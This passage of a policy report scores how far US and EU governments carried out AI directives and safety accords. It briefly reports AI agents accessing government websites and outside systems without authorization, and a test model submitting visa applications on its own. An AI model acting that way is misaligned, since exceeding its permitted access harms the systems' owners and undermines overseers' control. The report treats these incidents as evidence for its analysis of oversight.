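| Recommendation | Evidence by August 27, 2026 | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the financial market for computing power | No federal market; private firms were planning their own financing | Announced |
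| Open federal land to data centers | Energy had chosen four sites; its nuclear security agency had picked a company to negotiate a lease in South Carolina | Under way |
| Export packages of American AI technology | 78 applications; no package publicly chosen | Under way |
| Give agencies a toolbox for buying AI | GSA runs several purchasing services | Delivered |
| Evaluate advanced models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published evaluations of Chinese models | Delivered |

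Four of the five cases (80%) show some progress, and two (40%) are delivered. If "delivered" required evidence of the intended benefit, the rate would be zero. GSA was among the agencies that GAO faulted for not collecting lessons from AI purchases, so there is little evidence that the toolbox has improved buying across government. The public record also doesn't show how agencies use the model evaluations. The five cases were hand-picked, so they can't give a rate for the whole plan, but they show how much any completion rate depends on the scoring rule. Across the whole plan, counting the 54 partly implemented recommendations as complete would raise the rate from 7% to 59%.

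The Wilson Center found that departments had the best record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and a weaker one on those that needed construction, money from Congress or agreement with outsiders. It found no completed data centers or added electricity supply that it could attribute to the plan. It blames this more on the difficulty of building in the United States than on the administration. That explanation is plausible after only 13 months, but it would be easier to test if the plan had set a date for each stage of each project.

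Some observers had expected agencies to struggle. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025), Raj Korpan pointed out that the plan gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) sweeping tasks after the administration had canceled more than 1,600 of the agency's active grants. Stephanie Pell doubted that agencies could do the work after a purge of federal staff.

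The NSF has since announced a $400 million network of laboratories that researchers can operate remotely. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot under Biden's order, has supported more than 600 research teams, up from more than 150 in October 2024. The NSF evidently managed to start and expand programs despite the cuts, though it might have done more without them.

### The seven duties in the December order

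Executive Order 14365 is meant to stop states from burdening AI companies with 50 different sets of rules. *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, explains that an executive order can't override state law by itself. Federal law can, which lawyers call preemption. The order therefore directs agencies to challenge state laws in court, attach conditions to federal money, and look for ways to preempt state laws through federal rules. The duties and dates below come from the order's text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

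| Duty | Owner | Due | Status in early December 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | Attorney general | January 10, 2026 | Done January 9 | None |
| Publish a list of burdensome state AI laws | Commerce | March 11, 2026 | No sign of publication | Almost 9 months so far |
| Set conditions for leftover broadband money | Commerce | March 11, 2026 | Partial notice in September; no sign of the rest | Almost 9 months so far |
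| Explain when consumer protection law preempts state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; no sign of a final version | Almost 9 months so far |
| Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce's list | Not yet due | None, formally |
| Assess whether other grants can carry conditions about state AI laws | All agencies | No date | Not verifiable | Cannot be measured |
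| Recommend legislation to Congress | Two White House advisers | No date | Published in March 2026 | Cannot be measured |

Agencies had completed one of the four duties with fixed dates (25%) by March 11, and apparently no more by December. Of all six duties, including the two without dates, two are verified as complete (33%). The true number could be as high as three (50%), because agencies may have assessed their grants without saying so.

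The two completed duties were among the easiest. The attorney general created the task force in a short memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which named its leaders and participating offices. The legislative recommendation was four pages long, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* describes it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

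The recommendation followed the order's instructions fairly closely. For example, the order said the recommendation should not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety or on states' own purchases of AI, and it left both to the states. The order required the advisers to write a recommendation, but not to persuade Congress to pass it. In June, a bipartisan draft law in the House drew harsh criticism from leading members of both parties, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026).

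### After the missed deadlines

In late April, Axios asked about the three overdue duties. The White House replied that the administration had carried out "many bold and successful policy initiatives" on AI, and an official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead. The FTC's spokesman said the agency's statement would come out "very soon". Commerce did not respond.

The FTC released a proposed statement on July 1, about ten weeks after that promise and 112 days after the deadline. The commissioners approved the nine-page document 2–0 (PPC Land, 2026). The FTC argues that users reasonably expect an AI system to answer as accurately as it can, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law (PYMNTS, *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict*, 2026).

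The order called for a policy statement, but the FTC has only put out a draft, which is open for public comment until July 31 and which it could still change or abandon. "Under way" is therefore a better label for this duty than "complete", and with that label the lag is still growing. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) says the proposal carries out the order's instruction. On that reading, a tracker would record the duty as complete, with a lag of 112 days.

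The delay also gave Colorado time to change the law that was the FTC's main example. The order had singled out this law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that might lead to decisions disfavoring certain groups. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed those rules by July. The FTC aimed its proposal at the revised law instead.

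The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program pays for internet connections in places that lack them. About $21 billion was left after states had planned their construction, and they hoped to spend much of it on other things. The December order told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs the program, to deny states with "onerous" AI laws any money for uses other than construction, as far as federal law allows.

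Five days before the deadline, the agency's head, Arielle Roth, postponed the guidance. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that Roth wanted time to review the many public comments and hear from state officials again. On June 30, she told Congress the guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

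NTIA published a notice on September 3, but it covered only the cost of connecting more homes and businesses. A spokesperson said this was the guidance Roth had promised, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The agency met its new deadline only by doing a smaller task. It planned to address other uses once it better understood what the extra connections would cost, a process that could take up to 277 days, or until early June 2027. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators from both parties pressed for the "long-delayed" guidance at the end of September.

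There was no comparable draft or partial version of Commerce's list of state laws.

### Is the litigation task force litigating?

The attorney general created the task force by the deadline, but whether it has challenged any state laws is a more useful measure. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado's law two weeks earlier. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their systems affected racial and other groups, but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

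Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first move in court against state AI laws. The court soon paused the case at the request of both sides, because Colorado's legislators might replace the law.

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's announcement didn't mention the task force, but says the order may well have prompted the department to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department didn't immediately answer when asked about a connection. Some involvement by the task force is plausible, because an official from the Civil Division, which has a seat on it, spoke for the department in the announcement.

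In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI in a second suit, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, but did not become a party to the case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the filing cited the December order, which makes the link clearer than in the Colorado case. The department argued that Minnesota's definition of intimate images was broader than the federal one and would cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

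The Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had shown no sign of enforcing the order in court or by withholding money. This seems to overlook the Colorado case, although the department had joined a company's lawsuit there rather than filing its own. A tracker could reasonably mark the creation of the task force as "complete" and its challenges to state laws as "under way", noting that the department has not publicly credited its two interventions to the task force.

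In November 2026 the department created another AI task force, described in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, so it would be a mistake to count its cases as evidence that the department has carried out the December order.

### How one missing list holds up other work

Four of the order's other duties refer to Commerce's list, but they don't all depend on it to the same extent.

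- **The FCC's deadline** doesn't exist until Commerce publishes the list.
- **The broadband conditions** must exclude states whose laws are on the list. NTIA could write the rule first, but states wouldn't know whether it applied to them.
- **The litigation task force** can use the list but doesn't need it, as the Colorado case suggests.
- **The review of other grants** must cover laws on the list, but agencies can also consider other laws that conflict with the order.

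The order set the same deadline for the broadband conditions and the list. Even if Commerce had finished the list on that day, NTIA would have had no time to use it.

For the FCC, every day of delay at Commerce adds a day to its deadline:

FCC deadline = date Commerce publishes the list + 90 days

If Commerce had published its list on March 11, the FCC would have had until June 9, 2026. By early December, the FCC was almost six months behind that intended schedule, but its official lag was zero because it had missed no deadline. If Commerce published the list on December 31, the FCC would have until March 31, 2027, and by then it would only have to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national standard.

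The order doesn't forbid the FCC from starting sooner. But the FCC would then not know which state laws Commerce objects to when it considers whether a national standard should preempt conflicting ones.

When a duty's deadline depends on earlier steps, a tracker should record both the official deadline and the date the work would have been due if every earlier step had been on time. Otherwise, fewer agencies appear to be late when a missing document holds up more work. OMB's late memorandum had the same effect on how many agencies appeared late under the 2019 order.

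The list also shows that the same work can look different under two directives. The Wilson Center's review of the Action Plan mentions that the December order created a process for identifying state laws, and treats this as a sign of an active administration. When the review came out, Commerce was more than five months late with the main product of that process.

### Why the work was late

Axios called the overdue duties "tough assignments on a tight timeline". Agencies had 90 days, including the winter holidays, to devise new policies that would survive in court.

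This explanation fits the FTC best. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, notes that the agency's earlier policy statements, such as those on unfairness in 1980 and deception in 1983, summarized settled law. None of the FTC's consumer protection cases about AI appears to have led to a decision on the merits, so the agency had no body of decisions to summarize. TechFreedom thinks the FTC could at most explain how established principles might apply to AI. The order required the statement to go further and explain when federal law preempts certain state laws. Manatt likewise describes the administration's legal theories against state laws as fragile or untested.

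Legal difficulty is a weaker explanation for the missing list. Commerce had to identify laws that might compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which takes legal judgment, and a published list would give states something to attack. But the order left Commerce wide discretion over what counted as "onerous" and had already named Colorado's law, so it seems Commerce could have published a short list on time. Politics may also have mattered, because Republicans were introducing state AI bills too, and a list could have embarrassed the president's allies. Commerce has not given a reason.

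The reasons NTIA gave for its delay concerned public comments, state officials and construction costs. The agency may also have had legal doubts about the AI conditions, since the order limits it to what federal law allows.

The missed deadlines are therefore weak evidence that agencies lacked staff or skill. They may be due as much to the White House, which set the deadlines and made some tasks depend on others. Even competent agencies will have a low completion rate if a directive gives them 90 days for work that reasonably takes nine months.

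### Follow-through and merit

Completion rates do not measure whether the president should have given the instructions, and many critics of the December order are probably glad that so much of it is unfinished.

In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw its proposal, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published the article. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) asked for a revised policy, arguing that AI output is not neutral to begin with because companies shape it through their choice of training data and later adjustments. These critics would have considered a final statement on March 11 worse than a draft in July. People who think state laws threaten American AI companies would see the same delay as a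 failure.

Measuring lag can also penalize agencies for being careful. The FTC took public comment on its statement, which the order didn't require. The comment period accounts for only one month of the delay, but it let the critics object before the policy became final.

An order can also have influence before agencies finish carrying it out. Axios reported that the White House had intervened in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, which tracking agency deadlines would miss. Colorado revised its law while the order and xAI's suit were putting pressure on it, though this doesn't prove that either caused the change. Elsewhere the order seems to have done little to deter legislation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois passed a bill requiring independent audits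 of AI developers almost unanimously.

The Minnesota case most clearly shows the difference between follow-through and merit. The department's filing is some of the best evidence that the department is acting on the December order, so the filing would improve the order's record in a tracker. But the law the department opposes passed both chambers of Minnesota's legislature almost unanimously, and the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children.

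## The 2026 frontier-model orders and the accord with AI companies

While agencies were falling behind on the order against state AI laws, the administration issued new directives about the most powerful models. In June 2026 President Trump gave agencies 60 days to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a way for developers to show the government new models before release. In September, after several companies disclosed that their AI agents had got into outside systems without permission, six companies signed a safety accord with Trump. Agencies must carry out the June order, and part of what they produce is secret. It is up to the companies to carry out the accord, which is voluntary and had no dates until December.

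### The June order's deadlines

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains eight duties with deadlines. Five were due after 30 days, on July 2, and three after 60 days, on August 1.

| Duty | Owner | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the cyber defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | Not established |
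| Prioritize the cyber defense of military systems | Department of Defense | July 2 | Not established |
| Release binding directives and guidance on the cyber defense of civilian agencies | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | July 2 | Not established |
| Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Treasury, with other agencies | July 2 | Not established |
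| Determine whether existing grants can fund AI tools that detect such flaws | OMB | July 2 | Not established |
| Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | OPM | August 1 | Not established |
| Develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for the most capable | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | August 1 | Not established |
| Design a voluntary framework for early government access to those models | The same three | August 1 | An official said on August 3 that it was final |

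"Not established" means that completion is unconfirmed, which is a weaker claim than saying agencies left no evidence. It is therefore too early to give a completion rate for this order. A stricter reader could also count 11 duties instead of eight by splitting CISA's directives into their three aims and treating the classified tests and the threshold as separate products.

Some of the duties should be easy to check. CISA normally publishes its binding directives, and new hiring routes lead to job listings. The clearinghouse has to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so many people outside government would know whether it exists. OMB's duty is harder to check, because OMB could meet it by deciding privately that no grants were suitable.

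The first two duties are hard to score even though they have deadlines. Each requires officials to "prioritize" cyber defense within 30 days by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". Almost any step would satisfy that wording, and the order doesn't require a document. A ninth duty, for the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, is hard to score for the same reasons and also has no deadline.

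Some official evidence suggests that work was under way. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on September 23 about American efforts to test models, coordinate cybersecurity and give law enforcement tools against harmful uses, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. These efforts match several of the June duties, but a general description doesn't confirm that agencies finished any of them.

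### How early access is supposed to work

The director of the NSA uses the classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", a first group of users that the developer and the government choose together. This release is meant to let the partners use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

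The order caps access at 30 days but sets no minimum, so a single day would be consistent with the text. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft called for 90 days. The order also specifies that this part does not authorize a mandatory licensing or preclearance system for new models.

Developers can therefore refuse. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a policy research group, concludes in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the government's leverage comes from incentives and partnership. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may still be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place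 among the trusted partners.

### Scoring a framework nobody outside can read

The deadline was Saturday, August 1. On Monday, August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A tracker can divide the duty into smaller questions and score each one.

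| Question | Evidence on August 3 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework exist? | An unnamed official's word | A published summary, or confirmation from a developer |
| Was it on time? | It was final no more than two days late | The date on the final document |
| Does it cover what the order requires? | None | The text, or an inspector general's review of it |
| Do developers use it? | None | Statements about which models they shared, and when |
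| Does early access make models safer? | None | Records of problems that the government found and developers fixed |

Under the rules that Stanford HAI applied to Biden's order, this would be "not verifiably implemented", because the only evidence was the government's own claim. That label is right for the framework's contents but seems too harsh on the question of whether a framework existed, since the White House had planned a meeting with companies for the next day, presumably to discuss it.

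Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the framework, because detailed test results could help attackers identify the models most useful to them. The order classifies the testing process but not the framework. The government could publish the terms on which a company hands over a model, such as who may use it and how officials protect the company's secrets, without revealing anything about the tests. If it prefers not to, the inspectors general of the departments involved could probably confirm in a paragraph that the framework exists and covers the required elements.

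Company statements can fill part of the gap. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns. If a developer in that position also disclosed that the government had tested the model under the framework, outsiders would know that the framework exists and that at least one company uses it. They would learn little about other companies, and developers have a reason to disclose the government tests that went well but not those that went badly.

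Even full disclosure by the companies that take part wouldn't show how common participation is:

participation rate = covered models that developers shared / all covered models

The NSA decides which models are covered, and outsiders can't work out the list without knowing the threshold. If developers report sharing three models, that is 100% of the covered models if the NSA has designated three, but only 30% if it has designated ten. The government could publish the number of models designated and the number shared without naming any model or revealing the threshold.

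Developer participation also needs a separate entry from the agencies' duty under the order. The order required agencies to design a framework, and they would have met that duty even if no developer ever used it.

### A new name and an accord

Several disclosures about AI agents came out in September. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had accessed or probed American and Australian government websites without authorization. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Trump had dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier in the month, but on September 29 he signed an executive order and an accord with AI companies.

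Order 14434 contains no safety duties, according to Wiley's summary. It tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in new documents, as far as the law permits. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order set one deadline, which gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. The draft was therefore due on November 28. There was no public sign of it by early December, though Kratsios could have delivered it privately.

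This is one of the easiest AI directives to check, because anyone can search an agency's website for the old words. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found officials mostly compliant in early December. One State Department page described an agreement as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. Half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. A simple word count would exaggerate non-compliance here, because researchers may have chosen those names and the order leaves existing grants and documents unchanged. The new term also makes other directives slightly harder to track, because someone searching federal websites for an agency's "artificial intelligence" strategy could now miss it.

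The accord has more to do with safety. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House listed as SpaceX by December. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
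- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure problems get fixed.

The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

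### The task force and its reporting rule

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The force acted before it had adopted a charter. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. The next day, the force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the story. The force called reporting a national security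 obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Biden's order, by contrast, based its reporting rule on a statute. Unless some existing law already compels companies to report, the force's obligation seems little different in practice from a firm request.

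Compliance is also hard to measure. Outsiders can count only the incidents that companies report, so an increase in reports could mean more incidents or more honest reporting. The State Department learned of the May application about five months after it happened, but a fair measure of the company's reporting delay would start on the day the company discovered the incident.

The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The period ends on February 12, 2027. The force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. With it came a warning to AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan,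 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A tracker can easily check whether the force publishes something by February 12, but would need judgment to decide whether the force has settled how the government should handle the technology.

The names of these bodies are easy to confuse. Giella credits Clayton's force with new guidance on corporate compliance, but the guidance apparently came from a task force inside the Justice Department.

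### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines for more than two months. On December 3, members of the force met the six companies, and the White House then published a statement with five commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

| Commitment | Date | What would show it done | Would outsiders notice a failure? |
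|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | A description of the team and its powers | Probably not; a company could rename an existing team |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | The auditor's name and the scope of its work | Only if companies normally name their auditors |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | The published roadmap | Yes |
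| Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | January 31, 2027 | The standards, or the auditor's confirmation | Probably not |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | January 31, 2027 | The date and findings of the meeting | Probably not, and missing an aim arguably breaks no promise |

Companies have to announce only the roadmap, and the wording of that commitment is uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, describes the roadmap as "a process to implement internal controls". If a process is enough, a company could meet this commitment with a page that contains no dates. A company would mostly answer to itself on the other commitments, because under the accord the teams and auditors report to its own board committee.

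It would be a mistake to score the six companies as a group, since one that did nothing could hide behind the others. Five commitments by six companies make 30 separate items, of which 18 are due on December 31. Suppose that by New Year's Day five companies have published roadmaps, three have named auditors and two have described their safety teams. That is 10 verified items. The missing roadmap is a clear failure, and the other seven items are unverifiable:

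10/18 = 56% ≤ true completion rate ≤ (10 + 7)/18 = 94%

The deadlines are also poorly sequenced. Companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards are not due until a month later, so auditors may have no agreed standards to audit against during that month. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so it could meet before they are finished and will almost certainly meet before an auditor has reported on them.

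The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive its first report two years later without missing a deadline. The statement says auditors will "monitor model safety", while the accord called for them to assess whether the company's controls work. Checking the controls would be more useful for oversight, because an auditor who only tests finished models could miss an incident during training. It is also unclear who qualifies as an auditor. Two California laws signed in September could help clarify this by setting up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

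The companies are responsible for all five commitments, while the government is responsible for the June duties, the legal definition due in November, and the force's work due in February. If every company hired an auditor on time, that would reflect well on the companies, but it would not be evidence that agencies can carry out directives. The December statement doesn't appear to require the government to check the results, though the force could still do so by publishing, for each company, what it had seen and when.

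### For and against voluntary commitments

Speed is the best argument for the accord. The last of the December dates falls about four months after the companies signed, whereas OMB's guidance on agencies' own use of AI came out at least 26 months late. It is not clear that Congress could legislate instead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the House's earlier AI proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress and that consensus was "elusive".

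The other main argument is cooperation. Developers know far more about their models than the government does, and they may share more with officials who are not trying to punish them. Trump argued that the models' complexity makes them very hard for outsiders to get into. Vance also praised working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). There is some evidence for this view. Anthropic reported its visa incident before the force had issued any reporting rule, and OpenAI held back a model although no law required it to. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, not the only thing the companies would ever do.

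Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when doing so is expensive. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported, in an article Lau and colleagues summarize, that OpenAI staff had warned that the company was not supervising its model tests closely enough, but that executives had put the release schedule first. This matters for the accord because two of its four layers depend on employees whose warnings executives can ignore.

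Voluntary cooperation between competitors also carries a legal risk that a statute could remove. In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the companies' coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. The accord is not part of the suit, but it also calls for the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards.

The FTC can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as deception, so a public promise can have some legal force even without new legislation. Advocates therefore have a reason to press for published roadmaps and named auditors, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. Duball notes, however, that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

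The early commitments are probably a weak test of either view, because hiring an auditor costs these companies little. A better test would come if an auditor found, shortly before a model's planned release, that its controls don't work. The accord leaves it to the company's own board to make sure the problem gets fixed.

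## The EU AI Act's deadlines for governments

The European Union's AI Act, a statute that entered into force on August 1, 2024, regulates many of the companies that signed Trump's accord. Most of it concerns companies, but it also sets deadlines for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and for the 27 member states. They had to name regulators, explain the rules and arrange for technical standards before many of the companies' duties began. They missed most of those deadlines, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. Anyone scoring the Act has to decide how to count a deadline that lawmakers have moved.

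### The main dates

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

| Duty | Owner | Due | Delivered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
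| List the bodies that protect fundamental rights | Member states | November 2, 2024 | All 27 by June 17, 2026 | Not known |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | April 30, 2025 | Unfinished in November 2025 | More than 6 months by then |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | AI Office, with outside experts | May 2, 2025 | July 10, 2025 | 69 days |
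| Name national authorities | Member states | August 2, 2025 | 9 of 27 by June 17, 2026 | More than 10 months by then for the other 18 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Commission | February 2, 2026 | Draft on May 19, 2026; still a draft in late July | Almost 6 months by then |
| Start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models | Commission | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | None |

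The code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the legal duties on general-purpose models. Those duties began on August 2, 2025, so developers would have had 92 days to prepare if the code had been published on time. It was published 69 days late, which cut their preparation time by three quarters, to 23 days.

Technical standards turn a broad duty, such as managing risks, into steps that an engineer can follow. Regulators presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows the official standards. In 2023, about a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, so the experts started work while the Act could still change. These bodies are not part of any government, and the Commission can't order them to agree. If they don't deliver, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications".

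The Act required the Commission itself to publish guidelines on high-risk systems, with a comprehensive list of practical examples, "no later than 2 February 2026", according to Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*. A week before that date, a senior Commission official, Renate Nikolay, warned of a possible delay and stressed the need for legal certainty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that officials also wanted more time to consider comments from companies and others.

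Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission released a draft on May 19. That was 106 days after the deadline, and the law firm Paul Weiss still described the guidelines as a draft in late July. As with the Federal Trade Commission's proposal, a draft doesn't complete the duty, but a tracker could easily record it as complete. For example, IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, calls the document a draft in its title but begins by announcing that the Commission has "issued guidelines".

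### Naming the national authorities

Each member state needed at least one market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI systems, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organizations that test and certify those systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

The best later count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI. By June 17, 2026, nine states had designated both kinds of authority. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had designated neither. Germany, France, Spain and Poland, four of the five most populous states, were among the 12.

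The institute's notes also allow a rough count for the day of the deadline. Denmark's law took effect that day. Those of Italy, Slovenia and Finland took effect between October 2025 and January 2026. The notes give no effective date for the other five, which are Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania and Malta. The number of states that were ready on time was therefore between one and six:

1/27 = 4% ≤ share of states ready at the deadline ≤ 6/27 = 22%

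By June 2026, 319 days later, the share had reached 9/27, or 33%.

The European Commission's official list gives a similar total but a different set of states. A state with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact for the public and other governments. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight of these contacts on the Commission's list in March 2026. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also listed eight in April, three of them awaiting a final national decision. Only five of the states listed in April are among the institute's nine. The list had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, which the institute rates as clear, but it included Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, which the institute rates as partial. The two sources measure slightly different things, and an official list can lag behind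 national law. A forecaster who bets on "the number of states that have designated authorities" should settle in advance which source decides the bet.

All 27 states listed the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which was a much easier task because they could name existing bodies. Latvia listed only its ombudsman, while Belgium, Germany and Spain each listed 20.

### Powers, staff and money

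A state can name an authority without enabling it to do anything. Denmark and Spain show two ways that counting named authorities can mislead.

Denmark's 2025 law designated the Agency for Digital Government as the main authority, and two other bodies as additional market surveillance authorities, on the day they were due. But a year later, when rules took effect that require chatbots to identify themselves and companies to label deepfakes, Denmark had not decided who would supervise compliance. The 2025 law apparently covered only part of the Act. The previous government had introduced a bill on supervision, but it lapsed because of the March 2026 election, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told the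 newspaper that someone who found an unlabeled deepfake had no real way to complain.

Spain created an agency to supervise AI in 2023, before the Act was law, so it already had an organization that could hire and train people. Cullen International's *Few EU countries have yet designated authorities to enforce new EU rules* (2025) names Spain and Poland as the only states that had proposed an entirely new body for the job. Spain still counted as partial in June 2026 because its choice of notifying authority was in a draft law. Denmark, by contrast, had a legal framework on time, but it lacked the newer rules.

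Neither list covers staff or budgets. The Act requires authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, and member states must report on those resources to the Commission. At present, a regulator with two AI specialists and one with fifty each count as one designation. Publishing the reports would let outsiders compare their resources.

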